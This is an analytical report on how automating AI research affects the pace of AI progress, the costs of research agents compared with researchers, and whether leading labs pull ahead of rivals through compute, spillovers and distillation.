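Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is wrong for this reason, but they suggest the problem might matter less than it seems. Labs have had more compute every year, so they have looked for algorithms that make good use of it. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of compute might instead look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

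### Data, judgement and easy gains

Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks most of it does. Filtering poor text out of a training set helps a lot the first time, but leaves less to filter later. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning look like a more promising source of further gains, since AI can help make them and labs are still learning how to make them well.

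AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55 percent as much compute as before, which makes it 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making the same process a million times as efficient would only make training about twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help least where results are expensive to check, as with choosing a new network design.

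*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology. Greater efficiency gives a lab more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs all of its tasks done, a lab can't make up for a shortage of human judgement by running more copies of an agent that lacks it. The paper's model leaves out shortages of experiment and training compute, so it probably makes acceleration look easier than it would be.

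There is some direct evidence that agents run out of easy gains. In July 2026 METR published a test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human competitors spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each one percent speed-up. The agent found its first improvements for less than that, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run on code that skilled people had already optimised, and newer models may get further. Still, it is a reason not to assume that ten times as many agents would make close to ten times as many discoveries.

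### The case for a large speed-up

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. It assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. AI labour then grows in proportion to software quality, and whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

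If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If we ignore the losses from working in parallel, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. After a doubling that took 12 months, the next two would take about 10 and 8 months at r = 1.4, or about 14 and 17 months at r = 0.8.

The best data Eth and Davidson have are on image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate of r is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Because these figures count only some kinds of improvement in efficiency, Eth and Davidson add allowances for better use of models after training and for new abilities, each of which might double r. Their best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

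One objection is that human researchers achieved those returns while their supply of chips was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if small experiments are good enough, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over how small a useful experiment can be. If experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models, the reply fails. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make research compute and training compute go further by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run does not change.

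Davidson and Houlden (2025) later quantified the objection in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They lowered the median estimate of r to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after allowing for the shortage of compute and for AI becoming smarter. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first. They also assume that a lab could replace each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which in their median case makes software progress about eight times faster at the start.

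They combine these in a simulation and find about a 60 percent chance that the first year after full automation would bring at least three years' worth of AI progress, and a 20 percent chance that it would bring at least ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. The results depend heavily on the assumption that σ is 1. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute mattered equally, the extra researchers could at most double research effort.

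Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, expect less. They doubt that an acceleration based on software alone would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Training time could also slow progress, since each new model may take months to train. When Davidson and Houlden assumed that labs use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, their broad conclusion held.

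Progress could be very fast for a while even if r were below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.9 and AI capacity initially doubles every three days. The first year would bring about five years' worth of progress at the pace of early 2025, the second about a year and a half's worth, and the third about one year's worth. That first year could matter more to a company or a government than whether the acceleration lasted.

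### Is progress speeding up already?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures of AI ability by fitting several curves to older results and checking which best predicted newer ones. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI was doing little AI research in 2024, which suggests that one good idea from people can nearly double the pace of progress.

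The evidence for a further speed-up comes mostly from Anthropic, which calculates its own version of the ECI. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on where the new trend begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's figures from the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the new trend begins at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure is based on very few models, so one unusually good release could produce it.

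METR had data on more models, including unreleased ones. It put the pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good the best models were, so that part of the company's speed-up is only catching up. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

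Epoch AI's public scores also suggest a smaller change outside Anthropic. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150 and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, a score of 174. The best score therefore rose by about 19 points a year, only a quarter faster than the trend since early 2024. Part of that rise came from a jump in November that may not last. Comparing two models is crude, but a doubling of the pace across the whole industry should have been easier to see.

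METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up at Anthropic. It is much less sure of its guess that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from AI, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

Anthropic was more cautious in public, saying in an August 2026 document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that point. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling that is plausibly due to AI as a warning threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that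 the company's July models had already crossed it. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

None of these measurements shows whether the pace will keep rising. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analysed what METR's result could mean for 2027, according to a summary by Globaia. If the speed-up was a one-time jump, 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain is speeding up the next, the group's model gives four or five years' worth. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project and it may have missed some.

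A year earlier, most forecasters would have been surprised by a doubling in the pace of AI progress by now. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 8 percent. If ECI scores track effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Anthropic's growth rate had already about doubled by October 2026, while the rate for all developers was 1.4 times its earlier level. Three months before METR reported Anthropic's pace, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project had given less than a 4 percent chance of a pace that fast.

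## How does automation change what it costs to compete?

A frontier lab can now get more research labour by running more agents, without hiring anyone. If the agents are good enough, a company with more money could buy faster research, and a company with less might never keep up. But agents also help small companies, which can rent much of the same labour without competing for scarce researchers. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much a lab must still spend on research after paying for its agents.

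### Chips already cost more than people

Labs were spending more on compute than on staff before agents did much of their research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs except serving customers. The accounts of two smaller Chinese labs, which both went public in January 2026, show a similar pattern. MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about 2.5 times as much in the first half of the year. These staff costs include people who do no research, so the ratio of research compute to researchers' pay was even higher.

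AI labs spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 90 percent of that went to experiments, synthetic data (training data that AI models produce) and models it never released, rather than to final training runs. This estimate, from Epoch AI, is approximate because it relies on figures that OpenAI prepared for investors, which included a forecast for the last quarter. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

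Agents have added a new item to this budget. OpenAI reported that its coding agents' share of research compute rose a hundredfold in six months, which means it began at 1 percent or less, since a share can't exceed 100 percent. OpenAI also found that the median active user in its research department had agent use, measured in output tokens, that was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

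Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in October. The company's compute and infrastructure costs were almost four times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That total includes both research and serving customers, so it does not show how much research costs alone rose.

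*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs track the share of their research spending that goes to capital, mostly chips. This would help show whether chips are replacing people, but the share would also rise if a lab ran bigger experiments with the same staff. Labs would need to track the cost of running agents separately to distinguish the two.

### What agents cost next to researchers

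The median OpenAI researcher's agents cost just over $600 a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 of inference a day in August 2026, or $1.75 million a year. For comparison, OpenAI was offering a salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a specialist in the risks of self-improving AI, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026). Agents therefore cost a third to a half of that salary for the median researcher and four to six times that salary for the 90th-percentile researcher.

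The average must be well above the median. If the top tenth of researchers each use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40 percent use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day, or $235,000 a year.

OpenAI calculated these amounts at API prices, the prices outside customers pay, so its own costs are presumably lower. At a profit margin of 50 percent, which Epoch AI thought plausible for OpenAI in 2024, the median researcher's agents would cost the company $75,000 a year and the 90th-percentile researcher's $875,000. But if chips are scarce, the full price may be the better measure, because OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to someone else. The advertised salary also understates pay, because frontier labs give many researchers valuable shares. People still direct the agents' work, so none of these figures is the price of replacing a researcher.

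Agents are still a small part of a frontier lab's compute bill. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If 2,000 people worked in its research organisation (a number chosen only for illustration) and their agents cost $235,000 per person, the total would be $470 million a year, or about 1 percent of the $50 billion. Even if the true average per person were three times as high, the share would be only about 3 percent.

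### Hiring and pay

There is much less evidence about how this spending affects hiring and pay. Chan and colleagues think automation could lead companies to employ fewer researchers, and suggest tracking headcount to find out. Anthropic still expects to hire, since its prospectus lists hiring and keeping staff among the possible uses of the money from its share sale.

Agents could raise or lower researchers' pay. A lab that can give well-defined tasks to an agent has less reason to hire a beginner to do them. But if human judgement becomes the bottleneck, as Cunningham and colleagues think it could, the people who supply it would be worth more to labs.

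If a researcher directs $1.75 million of agent work a year and wastes 10 percent less of it than a colleague would, the lab saves $175,000. For someone who directs $150,000 of agent work, the same skill saves $15,000. Good judgement also saves experiment compute, which probably matters more. If labs base pay on these savings, the gap between their best-paid researchers and everyone else could widen a good deal. This is only an inference from costs, and pay also depends on how many other companies want to hire the same people.

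### Two labs with the same staff

Whether spending more speeds up research depends on what is limiting the research. Suppose labs A and B each employ 100 researchers, but A can spend $1 billion a year on research compute and B only $100 million.

In the first case, an agent that costs $250,000 a year can do everything a researcher does, and experiments need so little compute that they never delay anyone. Without agents, the two labs work at the same speed, even though A has more money. If each lab spends a fifth of its compute budget on agents, A gets 800 and B gets 80.

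In the second case, experiments are the bottleneck. Each idea costs $1 million to test, and 100 people already come up with 2,000 ideas worth testing each year. Neither lab can afford to test them all, so extra ideas from agents are no use to either.

| Case | Lab A | Lab B | A's speed relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can replace researchers, but neither lab uses them | 100 workers | 100 workers | 1x |
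| Agents can replace researchers, and each lab spends a fifth of its compute budget on them | 900 workers | 180 workers | 5x |
| Experiments are the bottleneck, and neither lab uses agents | 1,000 ideas tested | 100 ideas tested | 10x |
| Experiments are the bottleneck, and each lab spends a fifth of its compute budget on agents | 800 ideas tested | 80 ideas tested | 10x |

A's larger budget makes it faster in both cases, but automation creates that advantage only in the first. In the second, where experiments are the bottleneck, A was already ten times as fast because it could run more experiments, and spending on agents slows both labs down by a fifth. Catching up also costs B much more in the second case. B would have to spend another $180 million a year on agents to match A's 900 workers, but it would need another $900 million a year to test as many ideas as A could without agents.

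Money would matter less if human judgement were the bottleneck. If 100 people could direct only a limited number of agents and experiments, A would soon run out of useful things to buy and would do better to spend its money hiring B's researchers.

Real labs are somewhere between these extremes. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments in 2024 doesn't show where, because good research agents weren't available then at any price. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, projects how a leading lab would divide its compute once AI did the research. In this projection, the lab uses only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run the AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments, and 20 percent for synthetic data. These numbers are informed guesses. If they are roughly right, a poorer lab could fairly easily afford the agents but would find it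 much harder to afford the experiments they designed.

### Could a newcomer still compete?

The leading labs are committing to buy more computing capacity than any new company could. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up seven of Anthropic's contracts for capacity and gets $630 billion. Anthropic must pay 70 percent of this, about $441 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the same prospectus, puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $800 billion. A new company would need far less, because Anthropic is also buying capacity for its customers and some of the contracts last five years. But to get chips now, a newcomer would have to bid against buyers on this scale.

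It could still find some compute to rent. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Some owners of large data centres, including SpaceX, also rent to anyone who can pay, although SpaceX's customers already include Anthropic and Google.

Money may be a bigger obstacle than chips. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Parekh calculates that its compute spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. A newcomer has no such revenue and must pay for its chips with investors' money. OpenAI was in a similar position until recently. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that it spent $34 billion in 2025 against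 revenue of $13 billion, but OpenAI already had a very popular product to show investors.

The leading labs are also unlikely to cut back on research automation to save money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement Anthropic's core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

The price of agents, on the other hand, should not keep anyone from competing as long as the leading labs keep selling access to them. A startup whose 20 researchers all used agents as heavily as OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher would pay $35 million a year. That is a lot for an ordinary software startup, but investors have given new AI companies many times that amount.

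Newcomers may also be able to skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu argue that a company behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders and repeat it for a fraction of the original cost. If so, followers should devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's 9.6 percent, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent without its video models. Total spending is better evidence. Over roughly comparable 12-month periods, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, each 3 to 4 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Both companies released a series of models on those budgets, though neither was at the frontier.

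Anthropic's long contracts could even help newcomers if demand for AI is lower than expected, because Anthropic would have to keep paying while a company without such contracts could rent spare capacity cheaply. Some investors seem worried about weak demand. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that shares in three companies that provide AI computing capacity fell by more than 30 percent in October 2026 as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue.

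Some new ventures are betting that self-improving AI will need much less compute than the leading labs use. Sakana AI, an established Tokyo company, set up a group for recursive self-improvement in 2026 and argues that modest computing budgets will be enough. One of its systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets coding agents rewrite their own code, which raised their score on SWE-bench by 30 percentage points. Another found good solutions to hard optimisation problems in only 150 attempts. But the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the software around an existing language model, not the model itself, and both systems worked on problems where a computer could score each attempt. These results are good evidence that a small group can do useful research with agents, but they do little to show that it could train a frontier model.

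Recursive Superintelligence, which the computer scientists Jeff Clune and Richard Socher founded with others in 2026, aims to build AI that sets its own research questions and learns from answering them. It raised more than $650 million within a few months. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, $650 million would pay for about 11 days of compute, including the compute used to serve customers.

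OpenAI's 2024 budget is a fairer comparison for a company that only does research. Recursive Superintelligence's $650 million would have covered the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released that year, which cost about $500 million, but only about seven weeks of OpenAI's total research compute. The company could therefore afford a large training run if it already knew what to train. Clune sees a 10 percent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. If getting there takes experiments as expensive as OpenAI's, his company will need far more money long before then.

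## Would the leading lab pull ahead, or would rivals catch up?

A lab that can't afford the leader's experiments can still copy what the leader learns from them. So far, the best followers have stayed within a few months of the frontier. Even if that lag stays the same, faster AI progress would widen the gap in ability. The gap would grow without limit only if the leader's head start sped up its research faster than its advances leaked to rivals. The public data don't show this happening, but they leave out models that labs haven't released.

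### The same lag can mean a bigger gap

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and a rival follows three months behind the leader. Efficiency rises by a factor of 3^0.25, or about 1.3, in three months, so the rival needs about 1.3 times as much compute as the leader to train an equally good model.

Now suppose research becomes four times as fast, so that efficiency triples every three months. How the gap changes depends on whether and when the rival speeds up too.

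| Who speeds up fourfold | Efficiency gap after six months | Time since the leader was at the rival's level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.3x | 3 months |
| Both labs at once | 1.3x | About 3 weeks |
| The leader, then the rival three months later | 3x | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 6.8x | About 5 months |

If only the leader speeds up, its efficiency rises ninefold in six months while the rival's rises 1.7-fold, which widens the gap from 1.3x to about 6.8x. At its old pace, the rival would then need 21 months to reach the leader's level, even though the leader was at the rival's level only about five months earlier. Published lags nearly always count back to when the leader was at the rival's level, because nobody can observe how long a rival will take to catch up. A sudden acceleration at one lab would therefore look much less serious in published lags than it was.

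If two labs use the same training compute, a 1.3x gap in efficiency gives the more efficient lab a lead of a little under 2 points on the ECI, a measure of general ability. A 6.8x gap gives it a lead of about 12.5 points, or roughly ten months of progress at the pace since early 2024.

A fourfold speed-up is an extreme case. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts from Amodei's estimate that a lab becomes about four times as efficient each year. It considers what would happen if automation raised that to 4.8, 8 or 40 times, and describes the 40-fold rate as unlikely. A lab with a three-month lead would be 1.4 times as efficient as its rival at Amodei's rate, and 1.5, 1.7 or 2.5 times as efficient at the faster rates.

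### What keeps a gap from growing

A simple equation shows how spillovers limit the gap. Let G be the natural logarithm of the leader's efficiency divided by the rival's. Then

yearly change in G = d − sG

Here d is how much faster the leader's own research raises the logarithm of efficiency each year than the rival's does. The spillover rate, s, is how quickly the leader's advances reach the rival. A bigger gap leaves the rival more to copy, so spillovers narrow it faster. The gap, G, stops changing when it equals d/s.

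Suppose the rival's own research would triple its efficiency each year, while the leader works twice as fast and becomes nine times as efficient each year. Then d is ln 9 − ln 3, or 1.1. If s is 2, spillovers alone would close half of any gap in about four months. G settles at 0.55, so the leader ends up 1.7 times as efficient as the rival. If s is only 0.5, closing half the gap would take about 17 months, and the leader ends up nine times as efficient as the rival.

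Once the gap has settled, both labs advance at the leader's pace, and the rival gets half of its progress from spillovers. The rival is three months behind if s is 2 and a year behind if s is 0.5. The lag can't settle above 1/s years, or six months if s is 2, however fast the leader works. With s at 2, if the leader worked at four times the rival's speed instead of twice, the lag would grow only from 3 to 4.5 months, but the efficiency gap would grow from 1.7x to 5.2x.

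This changes if being ahead makes the leader faster, for instance because better models do better research. Suppose each unit of G adds f to the leader's advantage in speed. If f is smaller than s, the gap settles at d/(s − f). With s at 2 and f at 1, the leader in the example would end up three times as efficient as the rival instead of 1.7 times. If f is larger than s, the gap keeps growing.

Nobody has measured f, but the model of self-sustaining acceleration gives a rough idea of its size. If two labs have the same people and chips, both inputs grow threefold a year, and we ignore the losses from working in parallel, f starts at about 1.1 × (p − 1), where p is the product of the three elasticities that must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If p is 0.56, as in the first calibration, f is about −0.5. A lead would then shrink even without spillovers, because the leader would reach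 harder problems first and its better agents would not fully compensate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, p is about 1.2 and f is only 0.2.

p would have to be about 2.8 for f to exceed a spillover rate of 2. Research automation could therefore accelerate AI progress without, at least initially, leaving rivals behind. If progress kept accelerating, f would rise with it and eventually exceed any fixed spillover rate. This calculation also leaves out the leader's ability to turn its lead into revenue and buy more chips. RAND, a research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot contest it.

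### How advances reach rivals

**Publication** is the easiest way for a rival to learn a new method, since a good paper explains how to reproduce the improvement. The transformer spread this way after Google researchers published it in 2017. A lab that expects to benefit from its research within months has a strong reason to publish less. Publication may also help poorer labs less than it seems to, because many of the most valuable algorithms work best in large training runs. A rival with a tenth of the chips could gain little from such a method.

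Leaders can also learn from followers. When a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can study its design, including the labs ahead of it. If the leaders learn from these models but publish nothing in return, rivals catch up more slowly.

**Staff moves** spread unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed. According to Hyperdimensional, labs offer top researchers pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They are presumably paying partly for judgement, but a researcher who knows which experiments not to repeat could also save a trailing lab a lot of compute. Automation might weaken this channel. If agents run most of the experiments, each researcher may know only a small share of the results, and rivals can't hire the agents away. But the few people who direct the agents may know more about the lab's overall plans than any one researcher used to.

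**Theft** can close a gap at once. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood warned that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American AI. A rival that stole the weights (trained parameters) of the leader's best model would have that model, if it also had the chips to run it. But the rival couldn't learn from the weights how to train the next model. If the leader was working four times as fast as the rival, it would be 1.3x ahead again within a month. Stolen training code and research records might help the rival for longer.

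*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government develop security guidelines for protecting model weights and try them out in a government facility. A faster leader would lose more from a single theft, because the stolen model would save the rival more months of work.

**Renting the leader's model** lets a rival use it for research. This reduces d in the gap equation, because the rival's own research speeds up too. If output rises fourfold over 16 ECI points, as Anthropic's survey suggests, it doubles over 8 points. A rival limited to agents 8 points worse than the leader's would therefore get half as much research from the same staff and chips. Renting the leader's newest model would remove this handicap. The survey figure is probably too high, so the real handicap would be smaller.

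OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models, but this is difficult to enforce. An agent fixing a bug in training code looks much like one fixing any other bug. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. A leader could avoid the problem by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would give up sales of that model. Even then, rivals could run the best open-weight models on their own chips.

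### The dispute over distillation

Distillation lets a developer pay once for a stronger model's answer and reuse it as often as it likes to train its own models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In a 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents to teach a smaller model to do the same.

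Distillation passes on only some of a leading model's skills, and not the methods its developer used to create them. Training the student model also still takes computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A lab that only distilled would have to repeat the process with every generation and would have trouble overtaking the model it was copying.

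In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They allegedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of proxies, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a US company blocked them. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and significantly shortened their development time.

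Billions of tokens are a small amount compared with the trillions that a frontier model trains on, but a few thousand worked solutions to hard problems can teach a model more than the same amount of ordinary web text. The number of tokens therefore doesn't show how much of these companies' progress came from distillation.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs an American think tank and is critical of the Chinese companies, as calling it "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation, which is legal and common elsewhere,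 as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The present lag isn't enough to settle this argument. Suppose distillation is the only spillover and a Chinese lab stays a steady three months behind the leader. Its own research might run at a quarter of the leader's speed or at three-quarters, with distillation making up the difference, and the lag would be the same. If the leader then blocked distillation completely, after a year the lab would have fallen behind by another nine months' worth of the leader's progress in the first case, but only three in the second.

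Something a little like this test happened in autumn 2026. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, describes how US labs strengthened their defences against distillation and Chinese developers then went quiet for two months, which many people took as proof that they depended on it. In late October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index. The index's publisher, Artificial Analysis, said that the open-weight model would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. (Closed models are those whose weights the developer keeps private.)

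佘 considers this a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Another explanation for the quiet period is that Chinese developers had been releasing fast, cheap models instead of flagships. Moonshot attributes the improvement in the previous version, Kimi K3, to its own changes to the model's architecture, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Moonshot may also have collected American models' answers before the defences improved, or found ways around them. One release casts doubt on the strongest version of the American claim, but it can't show how much distillation contributed.

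### How far behind are the followers?

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between followers and leaders, since the best open-weight models come from companies behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon presumably has much better access to advanced chips than Moonshot, so chips alone don't determine which companies stay close to the frontier.

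These lags depend on when they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. On release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. These figures go back to 2024 and have no clear trend. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer.

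In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the ECI. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 was four months, or 8 points. Using the usual conversion, an open-weight developer would need about 3.4 times as much effective compute to make up 8 points, compared with 2.9 times for 7 points. An increase this small could easily be due to the timing of a few releases.

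The measured lag depends more on the choice of test than on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, deliberately or not, and its answers may end up in their training data. So the private figure is probably a better estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work.

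Followers are also further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. The four-month estimate came from short, narrow tasks. On longer simulated attacks, the best open-weight model was about as good as a closed model from seven months before. Automated research also depends on long chains of work, so a general index may understate how far behind a follower's research agents are.

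The cybersecurity lag has changed little since then. In AISI's later tests (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, did about as well as a closed model from June. Neither model could complete the hardest of the simulated attacks.

### The leading labs are closer together

The lab at the top of the rankings changes often. On October 23, 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Less than three weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

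Fable 5.1 came out at the beginning of September, which puts Google one to two months behind Anthropic by this measure. The order also varies by index. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on the Artificial Analysis index in October, Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

Frequent changes in which lab has the best released model show that no lab has a commanding lead in released models, but they are weaker evidence that knowledge spreads between labs. Three labs with similar talent and budgets would take turns leading even if they learned nothing from one another, because the lab with the newest model would tend to be ahead.

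METR found a much bigger speed-up at Anthropic than across all developers, a difference of almost 8 ECI points a year, yet OpenAI was still level with Anthropic in October. Anthropic may have spent part of the year catching up, as METR suspects, or OpenAI may have made similar gains from its own agents. METR's data also included unreleased models, so Anthropic could be further ahead internally than the public rankings show.

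### Do past lags predict future ones?

Past lags between labs mostly date from a period when people did nearly all the research. With automation, a lab can turn chips into research labour, and chips are much less evenly spread than talented people. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese lab with a perfect copy of an American model might therefore run far fewer copies of it as researchers and test fewer of their ideas.

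Copying may also take just as long when research speeds up. To distil a model, a rival has to wait for its release, collect its answers, train its own model on them and test the result. If this takes three months, the rival will be at least three months behind in whatever it learns this way, and each month will bring more progress than before. If the leader delays its releases, the rival has to wait longer. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in what their models can do. *RSI for AI*, an essay on the economics of self-improving AI, argues that one company would be more likely to take most of the market, and that distillation would be the deciding issue.

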